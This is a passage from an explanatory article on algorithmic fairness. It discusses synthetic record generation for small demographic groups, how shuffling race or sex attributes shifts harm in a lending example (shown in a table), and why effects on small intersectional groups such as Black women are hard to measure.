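New combinations add no new evidence, because the network learns from the same patients. Where the data include few Black patients, it has to fill the gaps with patterns from everyone else. That can reduce overfitting to a handful of people, but it cannot reveal a symptom that matters only for Black patients if the original records hardly show it.

Lu and Xu also generate records, and they report reductions of more than 25% in both the group gap and the violation of equalized odds. However, their result does not test creating records for a small group, because they trained each model on one racial group and tested it on the others, so the generator learned only from the training group. Their method also includes a second component designed to find patterns that hold across groups.

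Group size may matter less than developers assume. Ceccon and colleagues removed varying shares of the disadvantaged group's rows from the training data, up to all of them, and concluded that the literature overemphasises underrepresentation. A developer with limited time might do better to check the labels first.

### People in several protected groups

Shuffling one attribute can shift harm from one group to another. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from four groups with the same finances and discriminates only against Black women.

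| Group | Past approval rate | Best score, race shuffled | Best score, race and sex shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Black men | 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| White women | 60% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Black women | 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With race shuffled, the model cannot distinguish Black women from white women, so it gives all women the average of the two groups' rates. At a threshold of 0.5, it would approve every man and refuse every woman. Shuffling both columns avoids this, but everyone then scores 0.50, still below the 60% approval rate of the applicants the lender treated fairly.

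Experiments with several attributes have mostly tested other methods, such as FairICP and MirrorFair, which consistently helped the least advantaged race-and-sex group. These experiments do not show how well plain flipped copies work for Black women. Marchesi and colleagues evaluated Black patients and female patients separately, so their results do not show this either.

Such effects are hard to measure in small groups. If a test set contains 20 Black women and half of them get the favourable prediction, the standard error of that rate is 11 percentage points. The experiment would probably not detect a method that raised or lowered their true rate by ten percentage points.
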